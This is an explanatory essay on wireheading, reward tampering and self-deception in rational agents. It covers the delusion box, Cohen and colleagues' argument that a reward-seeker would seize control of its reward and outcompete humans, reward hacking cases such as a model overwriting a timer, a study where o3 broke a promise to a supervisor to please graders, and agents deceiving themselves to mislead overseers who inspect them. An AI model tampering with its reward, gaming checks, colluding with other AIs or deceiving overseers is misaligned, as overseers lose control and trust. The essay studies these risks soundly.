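The restriction that Everitt and Hutter add allows an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, the agent's forecast of the reward it will observe matches its forecast of the reward the true function would give. Fixing the sensor at +1 would make the agent certain of observing +1, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that +1 is the true value, so the restriction rules this out. Losing honestly has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent now prefers the neutral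 position.

The agent can still learn from rewards. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk there should. Rigging the sensor is like holding up a picture of milk while opening the door.

A small simulation tested the idea with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. The reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about value from two states known to have accurate sensors. Under most settings, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

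The result depends on several assumptions. The two forecasts must agree whenever the sensor is uncorrupted, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how designers could ensure this in general. The agent must have at least one permitted action, and its sensor must not become corrupted unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. The proof also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they listed extending it to a long series of actions as an open problem.

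For the no-delusion thesis, the fact that designers imposed the restriction matters more than any of these assumptions. Without it, the agent falsifies its evidence, and better planning would only help it do so. Value reinforcement learning shows how engineers might prevent wireheading, but it doesn't show that rational agents avoid it by default.

### Whether the goal refers to the right thing

Omohundro's chess machine refuses to tamper only if its model correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning". For simple games, a programmer can write those concepts into the model. Hibbard's agents have to learn their models, so their designers must describe the goal before knowing what the model will contain. In his example, a utility function is worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its model that fits the description of John Smith, then something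 that fits "healthy". If it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking.

Matching a goal to almost the right thing could be worse than finding no match. If "John Smith is healthy" became attached to an entry in a hospital database, the agent would edit the entry. Its designers would call this wireheading, but the agent would have achieved exactly what it valued and would have no false beliefs about it. Everitt and Hutter note that Hibbard's argument has a related gap, because some utility functions assign high utility to self-delusion itself. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a goal about the world can also be a goal about the sensors.

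Even a good match may not last, because an agent may learn something that changes its basic categories so that its old goal no longer fits them. Yampolskiy lists this "ontological crisis" among the ways an agent could go wrong. An eighteenth-century machine built to conserve phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would face this problem on discovering oxygen. Yampolskiy adds that a clever agent might change its categories on purpose to make its goal easier to achieve. The chess machine's reasoning counts against this while the old goal has a clear meaning, but offers little guidance once that meaning is gone.

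Some defenders of the argument limit its scope accordingly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* restricts its claims in a footnote to future systems whose utility functions value states of affairs, excluding the reinforcement learners of its day, which might take control of their own reward.

Yampolskiy also suggests that even an agent with a well-defined goal, once it fully understood its own design, might conclude that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and so adopt an easier one. An expected utility maximiser has no such purpose. The chess machine maximises wins, and "achieve whatever goal I have" would be a different utility function that someone would have to give it. The suggestion is more plausible for people, who have no explicit utility function. Yampolskiy thinks this is why some people wirehead, and he expects those who are devoted to a cause to do so less.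 He also cites research that found more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. This is some evidence against the view that intelligence alone protects against wireheading, though trying a drug is very different from giving up everything else for it.

### Whether the agent can foresee the change

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but Yampolskiy objects that a real agent would find an unlabelled pill and have to guess. Even if the agent could predict the effects of changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which would be a superhuman achievement, it would get one such decision in every hundred wrong. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, so Yampolskiy concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone switched it on.

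If each decision carried a separate 1% risk of error, the chance of getting *n* decisions all right would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 37% for a hundred decisions and roughly 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. But very few of a machine's trillions of decisions would be about rewriting its own goals, and its errors need not be independent. An agent that understands a certain kind of change will probably judge it correctly every time. One that misunderstands it may be wrong every time, so checking the same change a thousand times may not catch the mistake.

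The agent can also refuse a change, as Gandhi could refuse an unlabelled pill. Suppose the chess machine expects to win 1,000 games without modification. A proposed change has a 99% chance of adding extra wins and a 1% chance of ruining the machine so that it never wins again. The expected gain is 0.99 times the extra wins, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 games. So the machine should refuse unless the change would add at least 11 wins. It has good reason to turn down small improvements that it doesn't fully understand, and Yampolskiy's calculation leaves this out.

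His objection still partly holds when the improvements are large. A change that would double the machine's wins is well worth a 1% risk of ruin, and so is the next one. After a hundred such changes, the machine has only a 37% chance of having escaped ruin, even though each gamble was rational at the time. Ruin need not mean self-delusion, since a faulty change could break the machine in other ways. Still, the argument from present goals shows only that a rational agent would not knowingly corrupt its own goals. Hibbard accepts this limit, writing that an agent may make a mistake or fail to stop others from corrupting it.

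Agents with less foresight are more vulnerable to wireheading. Tomasik suggests that agents may avoid it either because they are too limited to know how to do it or because they are clever enough to see that it would harm their goals. Agents between these two levels are at risk because they can change the counter but can't work out the consequences. Eurisko may have been one of them. *Preference stability* likewise allows that less advanced agents might not know which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. This doesn't refute the thesis, which is about *sufficiently* rational agents, but real systems might have to pass through this intermediate level first.

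### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Yudkowsky's folk theorem also conflicts with *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, in which Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can drop its goal without being instrumentally irrational.

A critic of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day but doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she stops painting. According to the paper, she never fails to take the means to a goal while she has it.

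The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly chooses something that will prevent it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to an end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. They argue that by the time Marian fails to get a blue wall, she no longer has that goal.

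The exception is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. By that standard, Marian falls short on the first day, whatever she wants on the second. Similarly, suppose a mother wants her children to have her house after she dies, but never gets round to making the will this requires. Her goal fails when she is dead and has no goals, but she neglected the means to it while she was alive.

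Other critics put the disagreement in terms of utility functions. An agent can score each future moment by the goal it has now, or by whatever goal it will have at that moment. An agent that uses its present goal will normally protect that goal, while one that uses its future goals would, if it could, immediately give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had the present-goal agent in mind, and so does anyone who applies the expected utility formula with a fixed *u*.

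Southan answered that the paper does not depend on any particular utility function and does not predict what agents will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational, and claimed only that abandoning it is not *irrational*. That leaves the default tendency to keep goals mostly intact. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to reach a compatible result, that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if they are picked at random.

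If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an agent can fake success in some ways without choosing the wrong means to its goals. A chess machine that stopped wanting to win and began raising its counter instead would not have made that mistake, and neither would Eurisko when it lowered its standards. But a machine that raised its counter while still wanting to win games would be making it, because it would be neglecting a goal it still had.

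## When feeding itself false signals is an agent's best choice

The chess machine leaves its counter alone because it cares about games. An agent that wants only reward can foresee the effects of tampering just as clearly, but it chooses the false signal because it cares about the counter and expects tampering to score higher than honest work.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examined which kinds of agent would feed themselves false signals. Its agents are based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but the idealisation is useful here because if such an agent deludes itself, poor reasoning can't be the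 cause.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divided the agent's surroundings into an *inner environment*, where everything real happens, and a delusion box that stands between it and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The inner environment produces an observation *o*<sup>e</sup>, the box runs the program *d* on it, and the agent receives the result:

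*o* = *d*(*o*<sup>e</sup>).

At the start, the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can later replace the program with any other, such as one that shows sunshine whatever the weather. Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent shortcuts that an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

They considered four agents, which differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

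Each observation gives the reward-seeking agent a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximize the total over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace that number with 1 and leave everything else alone. It can still see the world accurately, and Ring and Orseau point out that this makes it unlike a human drug user, whose reasoning suffers.

The goal-seeking agent earns one point when its observations satisfy a stated condition, and the point halves in value with each step of delay. Suppose the condition is seeing a finished jigsaw puzzle. Doing the puzzle takes ten steps, but three fake images from the box would also satisfy the condition. If the box exists, faking is worth 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8, while doing the puzzle is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024. The agent therefore prefers faking if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in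 128.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated enough to cause mistakes, so the agent sets the box to produce something monotonous, like an endless row of zeros. Both this agent and the goal-seeking one blind themselves, because they have to replace their real observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent values ruling out possible worlds. It can learn that it has a delusion box, but after that, false observations can't help it work out which of many possible inner environments lies behind the box, so it has to observe that environment directly. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, which still allows occasional use. Their argument covers an ideal version of the agent that already knows how the world will respond to its actions, and they expect similar behavior from a version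 that is still learning.

They present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can. The reasoning about the first three agents is still hard to fault, since the box can directly produce whatever each agent values. This includes the goal-seeking agent, because its goal is a condition on its observations, whereas the goals of the chess machine and Hibbard's model-based agents are conditions on the state of the world.

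### How sure the agent must be

Ring and Orseau calculated how confident a reward-seeking agent must be that it has a delusion box before it will definitely use it. P(DB) is the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ is the average reward it gets per step by working honestly.

If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, it receives at least 0. The attempt is therefore worth at least

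P(DB) × 1.

If the agent ignores the box and the box exists, it receives r̄ on average. If there is no box, it receives at most 1, because no reward is higher. Honest work is therefore worth at most

P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄).

The agent is sure to use the box once the first amount exceeds the second:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄).

Moving the last term to the left gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, and so

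P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.6 by honest work will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists, since 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. An agent that earns 0.9 may not use it until it is about 91% sure. An agent that earns nothing by honest work will use it by the time it thinks the box is more likely to exist than not.

The calculation strongly favours honesty because it assumes that, without a box, an honest agent would get a perfect reward and one that tried to cheat would get nothing. This is why Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" the threshold. If honest work instead earns r̄ whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt to cheat still earns nothing, the agent prefers the attempt once P(DB) is greater than r̄. The agent earning 0.6 then needs to be only 60% sure that there is a box. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any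 chance of success is enough.

Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires. A real agent might never discover its box, or might discover it only after becoming very capable.

### What foresight does for a reward-seeker

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built simplified versions of AIXI that run in a web browser, one of which can wirehead. This agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives rewards, but another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every observation carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>. Because the agent plans six steps ahead, it searches for the dispenser as normal until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. From then on, every action brings the maximum reward, so it has no reason to do anything useful.

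Aslanides designed the demonstration to illustrate the theory, so the outcome is hardly independent evidence for it, but it does make the role of foresight clear. Foresight keeps the chess machine from deluding itself, whereas the agent on the grid behaves well only while it doesn't plan far enough ahead to see that wireheading is the better option, and improving its planning would make it wirehead sooner.

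The same thesis found a weakness in some knowledge-seeking agents. Once an agent had worked out the rest of the maze, the only unpredictable thing left was the dispenser, which gave rewards at random. Agents that valued any surprising observation stayed there indefinitely and stopped exploring. An agent that valued changes in its beliefs didn't get stuck, because it eventually had nothing more to learn from the random rewards. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker also looks for surprising observations. This is harmless in their model, where the world is a program without randomness and every surprise is informative. In a noisy world, such an agent would have good reason to use a delusion box that could produce random static.

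The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a human version of the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an *experience machine* that could give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. Someone who refuses for this reason resembles the chess machine. A person who cared only about how life felt would have no such reason, and entering the machine would be a mistake for them only if it didn't work as promised.

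Unlike the person in the tank, who believes that the experiences are real, the reward-seeking agent knows that its reward is fake and has accurate beliefs about everything else. It is epistemically rational, and it has chosen the best means to its goal. As with the miser, a critic can fault only its goal, so the no-delusion thesis fails for this agent unless "rational" is used in its substantive sense.

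### Guarding the false signal

Ring and Orseau's second result suggests that a reward-seeker is not necessarily harmless once it has set its box to 1, even though it seems to need nothing more. For this result, they removed the assumption that nothing could damage the agent, and let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program.

For comparison, they described a *survival agent*, which earns a point at every step where its program is still the original one. They then considered a simple case in which the only possible change to the reward-seeker's program is for the environment to replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward-seeker can also still see the true reward in the rest of its observations, so it loses no information by using the box.

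While the original program is running, the best possible reward-seeker keeps the box at 1. Once that program is replaced, the reward is always 0. The reward-seeker therefore receives 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is also when the survival agent earns a point. The two agents look equally far ahead and give every future the same score, so they make the same choices. The designers' intended task no longer affects the reward-seeker's behaviour.

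Ring and Orseau argue from this special case that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could act just like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". The other agents' behavior is less clear-cut. The goal-seeking agent might first look for safety, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, before turning to the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice because it must watch the world to avoid danger, but will make wrong predictions whenever it watches. Even the knowledge-seeking agent has to protect its program so that it can go on learning, though it gains nothing from surviving without learning.

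The no-delusion and restraint theses are linked because an agent that fakes its reward has a reason to seek power. People who notice the faking are likely to switch the agent off, which would end the reward. The agent could make this less likely by controlling electricity, hardware and the people nearby.

A wish to survive does not always lead to a wish for power. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's program whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it one step later. After enough experience of this, the agent never takes that action again, even if it has become safe. An agent that cautious might spend its life hiding. To conclude that it would seek power instead, one has to argue that hiding would be less secure than taking control.

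### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make that argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explained it at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

It begins with a magic box, very different from Ring and Orseau's, that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number correctly measures how good the world is, which is exactly what the designers care about. A camera reads the number and sends it to a reinforcement learner as its reward. The learner can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal model*, or the number that the camera sees, which is the *proximal model*. Both models fit the evidence perfectly as long as nothing has blocked the camera.

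The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not start out overwhelmingly biased towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it secure control over its reward.
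6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat much weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera, and sees which number becomes its reward. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model. Its best plan is now to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible.

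Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent would not settle for a small intervention, such as changing a value in its own memory. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off the next day, so it would get little reward over the long run. The agent would also need to remove anything that might ever interfere, including people and comets. It would seek more energy and better defences even if they only raised its chance of keeping the reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers concluded that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. They wrote in The Decoder that deploying one would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

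An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the new evidence would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees except when somebody presses the button that cancels it. Such exceptions might eventually make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and Cohen thought the idea worth investigating.

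Using other AI systems as guards might not help. If the guards also seek reward, the advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them in return for being left alone, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. The third probably fails for a chess program, because the program would treat "I get reward for winning" as far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that it could tamper with. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because it would lose too large a share of them by experimenting. Cohen has also designed agents that do not meet the second.

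The fifth and sixth assumptions, which take the argument from tampering to catastrophe, are strong. Suppose the agent can earn an average reward of 0.9 indefinitely by working honestly. If it tries to seize control and succeeds, it earns 1 indefinitely, but if it fails, people switch it off and it earns nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. Cohen agrees that if an agent can't take over, doing anything that looks bad is a poor way to get long-term reward. If the argument is right, a reward-seeker will behave well until it is confident it can take over, so a good record is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

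The false signal may not explain all the power-seeking, since Cohen says that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to make certain that the world stayed good. The models differ in who benefits, because the agent needs the world to go well to get its reward under the distal model, but needs only the camera and whatever protects the camera under the proximal model.

### Whether a system trained by reward wants reward

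Ring and Orseau define their agent as one that wants reward. Engineers instead use reward to train a system, which may or may not end up wanting reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. In the kind of training Turner discusses, a system tries something, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. The reward can shape the system without the system thinking about it. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to breeding dogs. A breeder who always picks the puppy that is best at a trick will get dogs that are good at the trick, even though the dogs never know about the selection.

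Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If its trainers had rewarded it for eating pizza, it would give up the pizza to get the reward. An agent that had come to want pizza would choose the pizza instead, so it would have no reason to use a delusion box that offered only the reward.

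A note added in 2023 limits the essay to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. AIXI plans with such a model, so Turner's argument does not contradict Ring and Orseau's. The boundary is less clear in practice, because model-free training can produce a system that plans internally.

Cohen gives two replies. The first concerns an agent that has to master a long series of unfamiliar video games. To learn what counts as success in each game, the agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It could interfere with the physical process that delivers that observation. The second reply is that a system is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it tries to.

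I think the video-game reply proves less than Cohen needs. It shows that a capable agent must use the signal, but using a signal as evidence is different from valuing it. A cook who relies on a thermometer doesn't hold it over a flame to get a higher reading, because the goal is a cooked roast. A critic of Cohen's argument made a similar point about a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation. The monk understands where the reward comes from but isn't trying to get it, and he refuses the narcotics because they would change what he cares about.

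Cohen's terminology makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen regards both as descriptions of the same agent, which has an enormous bias towards the distal model. Both sides could therefore agree that some trained systems would leave their reward signal alone. They differ over how often training will produce that bias in systems that act freely in the world, which can't be determined from the mathematics of AIXI or the definition of reinforcement learning.

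Training can be compared to human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants, though few people today make that their main aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. It has had little time to adapt anyone to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a system on imagined situations of this kind and quickly remove habits that missed some reward. The reply assumes that future training will work this way and search thoroughly enough to find such cases.

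Even an agent that did not care about reward might want to control it. Turner's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who suggests that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason. This motive could lead to the same struggle over control of the button, though it would not lead the agent to delude itself.

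In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner keeps the main claim but drops one of the arguments for it. Turner had argued in 2022 that training could not strengthen a desire for reward because a system has no concept of reward early in training. But language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including discussions of reward and of AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

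The follow-up also separates wanting reward from *specification gaming*, satisfying the literal wording of a task in a way its designers did not intend. A model that copies the expected answers into its code to pass a test has gamed the specification without touching the reward signal. Turner says that almost all the misbehaviour seen so far is of this type, and that models very rarely rewrote their own reward function in an experiment that gave them the chance. A commenter replied that one model, which was supposed to minimise a program's running time, overwrote the timer to return zero. That model interfered with the measurement, but it meets Turner's definition only if it would also have turned down a faster program to keep the false reading.

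### Testing for a desire to please the grader

Two systems with different aims can behave identically when doing the task also earns the reward, so researchers have to separate reward from task to tell the systems apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the program or person that scores its work.

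The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the leadership's.

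The comparison rules out some innocent explanations, such as that any model could use comprehensions more often after training on documents that mention them. Both sets of documents discuss comprehensions and loops, and differ only in who prefers which.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed fairly flat and near zero, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

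The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. What o3 thought graders rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. In a separate test, the researchers asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

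To check the method, the researchers also tried it on models that others had deliberately trained to game their tests. One, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5. This matched its creators' view that it had learned to game tests less deeply.

These results count against the idea that reward only shapes a system from outside, because at least one training run produced a model that increasingly acted on its beliefs about the grader, even against its developers' stated wishes. The results do not show that the model would use a delusion box. The coding tasks asked it to choose between two styles that were both real ways of doing the work, and neither choice let it take over the grading or collect reward for work it had not done.

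We also can't tell from the grader gap why a model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it might value approval for its own sake, or might seek approval to avoid being modified, so that some other goal survives. Once nobody could modify it, a model that sought approval only for protection could lose interest in it, but a model that valued approval for its own sake would still want it and would have a reason to take control of whatever provides it.

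## When a rational agent would rather not know the truth

A reward-seeker that sets its delusion box to 1 knows that the reward is fake, so its beliefs about the world can stay accurate. A woman who leaves a letter from the hospital unopened hasn't tampered with anything, but she lacks a true belief that she could easily have. Other people hold a false belief because it suits them. Whether a rational agent would avoid information or hold a convenient false belief depends on what information is worth to it, and decision theory starts from a strong presumption that the agent would want to know the truth.

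### Good's theorem

The presumption comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility.

Suppose a prize lies under one of two cups. The agent thinks it is under the red cup with probability 0.6 and under the blue cup with probability 0.4, and it wins 10 coins for a correct guess. If it has to guess now, it should say red and expect 6 coins. But it may first ask a spectator, for free, who gives the correct answer 80% of the time whichever cup hides the prize. The agent then has four policies to choose from:

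| Policy | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Say red, whatever the spectator says | 6 |
| Say blue, whatever the spectator says | 4 |
| Repeat the spectator's answer | 8 |
| Say the opposite of the spectator's answer | 2 |

The agent repeats the spectator's answer and expects to win 8 coins. If it hears "blue", the probability of blue rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so it has reason to change its guess. A spectator who was always right would raise the agent's expected winnings to 10 coins. If the spectator were right only 55% of the time, repeating the answer would earn 5.5 coins on average, so the agent would ignore the spectator and say red, for an expected 6 coins.

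The general proof works the same way. After each possible answer *e*, the agent takes the option *a* that is best given that answer. Given that answer, this option is at least as good as the one it would have taken without asking. Because this is true for every answer, it is also true on average:

Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).

The left side is the value of asking first, and the right side is the value of choosing at once. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants the highest possible national income. If the government gives each US state the tax regime that produces the most income there, national income can't be lower than under any single regime for the whole country.

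Information is useful for so many goals that Tarsney counts it as a way of gaining power. But Good's proof depends on several assumptions:

- Looking costs no money, time or lost opportunity.
- Looking does not change anything that the agent's success depends on.
- After looking, the agent will update its beliefs correctly and choose by the same utility function as before.
- The agent maximises expected utility and has a definite probability for each relevant possibility.
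- Looking tells the agent exactly which of several incompatible answers is true.

The agent must also be free to ignore what it learns. If it had to repeat the answer of the spectator who is right 55% of the time, asking would leave it half a coin worse off on average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for a more cautious agent that judges each option by its worst plausible expected value. Free information can hurt this agent too, but only if the agent has to act on it.

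### Rational ignorance

The assumption that information is free fails most often. The spectator who is right 80% of the time raises the agent's expected winnings by 2 coins, so the agent should not pay 3 coins for the answer. Economists use the term *rational ignorance* for not learning something because it is worth less than the money, time or effort needed to learn it. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's theorem doesn't imply that people should have every accountant check their tax return, or read everything on a subject before writing about it.

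Thinking also takes time and memory, which are limited on every real computer, so any artificial agent will be rationally ignorant of a great deal. This doesn't threaten the no-delusion thesis, because an agent that declines to pay the spectator still gives red a probability of 0.6, which is what its evidence supports.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the standard view that every apparent exception to Good's theorem involves a hidden downside to learning. This is a reasonable description of some of the cases below, but it does little to explain when the downside arises or who bears it.

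### When others react to what an agent knows

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless the man opens the safe and hands over the gold. If the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. So the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He announces that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

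Parfit named the case after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* suggested the solution. Not knowing something could have the same effect as the drug. If the man had forgotten how to open the safe, and the robber could see that he had, threatening him would be pointless.

Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that what the man did under its influence was not. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit (2001) replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story about two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide their intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first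 threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Refusing would be suicidal, even though it was sensible to become someone who refuses. If Parfit is right, a sufficiently rational agent could have good reason to become less rational. In the example Omohundro credited to Shulman, the agent makes a similar choice when it gives itself a visible desire for revenge.

These strategies work only if other people can tell what state the agent is in. Parfit observes that someone who can lie convincingly would do better to seem trustworthy and remain selfish, so altering one's own mind is worth the trouble only when a lie would fail.

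William von Hippel and Robert Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, use a similar idea to explain why people deceive themselves. They propose that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar who believes the lie shows no signs of lying, doesn't have to keep two stories straight, and may be punished less if caught. Flattering beliefs about oneself also increase confidence, which has social advantages.

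The evidence for this is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a study by Lamba and Nityananda in which students predicted their own and each other's grades. Students who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by their classmates, as the theory predicts. But McKay and Dennett cite data suggesting that people consider strong self-deceivers less trustworthy. Other critics argue that humans are poor at detecting lies, so liars have little need to deceive themselves. McKay and Prelec add that not caring about the truth would hide a lie equally well, and the liar would still know the facts.

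Researchers also disagree about whether a self-deceiver keeps a hidden accurate belief. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, thinks this is essential because it keeps the person in touch with reality. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, had already objected to an earlier version of Trivers's theory, arguing that an unconscious true belief doesn't help anyone to lie and might produce telltale signs of its own.

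An AI agent's overseers might be able to read its memory or internal reasoning. If they could read its beliefs well enough to catch any lie, an agent that wanted to mislead them would have a reason to make itself believe what it wanted them to believe. Better inspection could therefore make self-deception more useful to a dishonest agent, though acting on a false belief would also make the agent worse at achieving its goals.

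An agent can also lose by learning something when others have predicted its behaviour. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no information, and puts a dollar in that one. Someone then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If you pick without reading the note, you are sure to get the dollar. If you read it and follow it, you get only 90 cents on average. Programs are especially easy to predict, because anyone with a copy of one can run it beforehand and see what it does.

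### When the agent will want something else later

Good's theorem assumes that the agent who acts on the information has the same preferences as the agent who gathers it. People often fail to meet this condition because they give extra weight to the present.

Suppose a woman will decide at a party tomorrow whether to smoke. Smoking would give her 4 units of pleasure and later do her either 6 or 14 units of harm, and she considers the two amounts equally likely. She gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. Today both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she discounts them equally and doesn't want to smoke even if the harm is only 6. At the party, though, she will count the pleasure in full and the harm still at half.

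A free test, available only today, would show which level of harm applies to her. If she doesn't take it, she will go to the party expecting 10 units of harm, count that as 5, and not smoke. If the test result is 14, she still won't smoke. But if it is 6, she will count it as 3 and smoke, which she now considers a mistake. The test can only make things worse by her present standards, so she declines it.

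Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a fuller model in which the person can keep learning and consuming over time. They show that she may stop gathering free information before she knows the truth, and that all her successive selves are better off in any equilibrium with such ignorance than in the one where she learns everything.

The same bias can lead people to use ignorance as an excuse rather than as a means of self-control. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free calorie information, and those at risk then ate significantly more. They seem to have avoided the information because it would have made them feel guilty.

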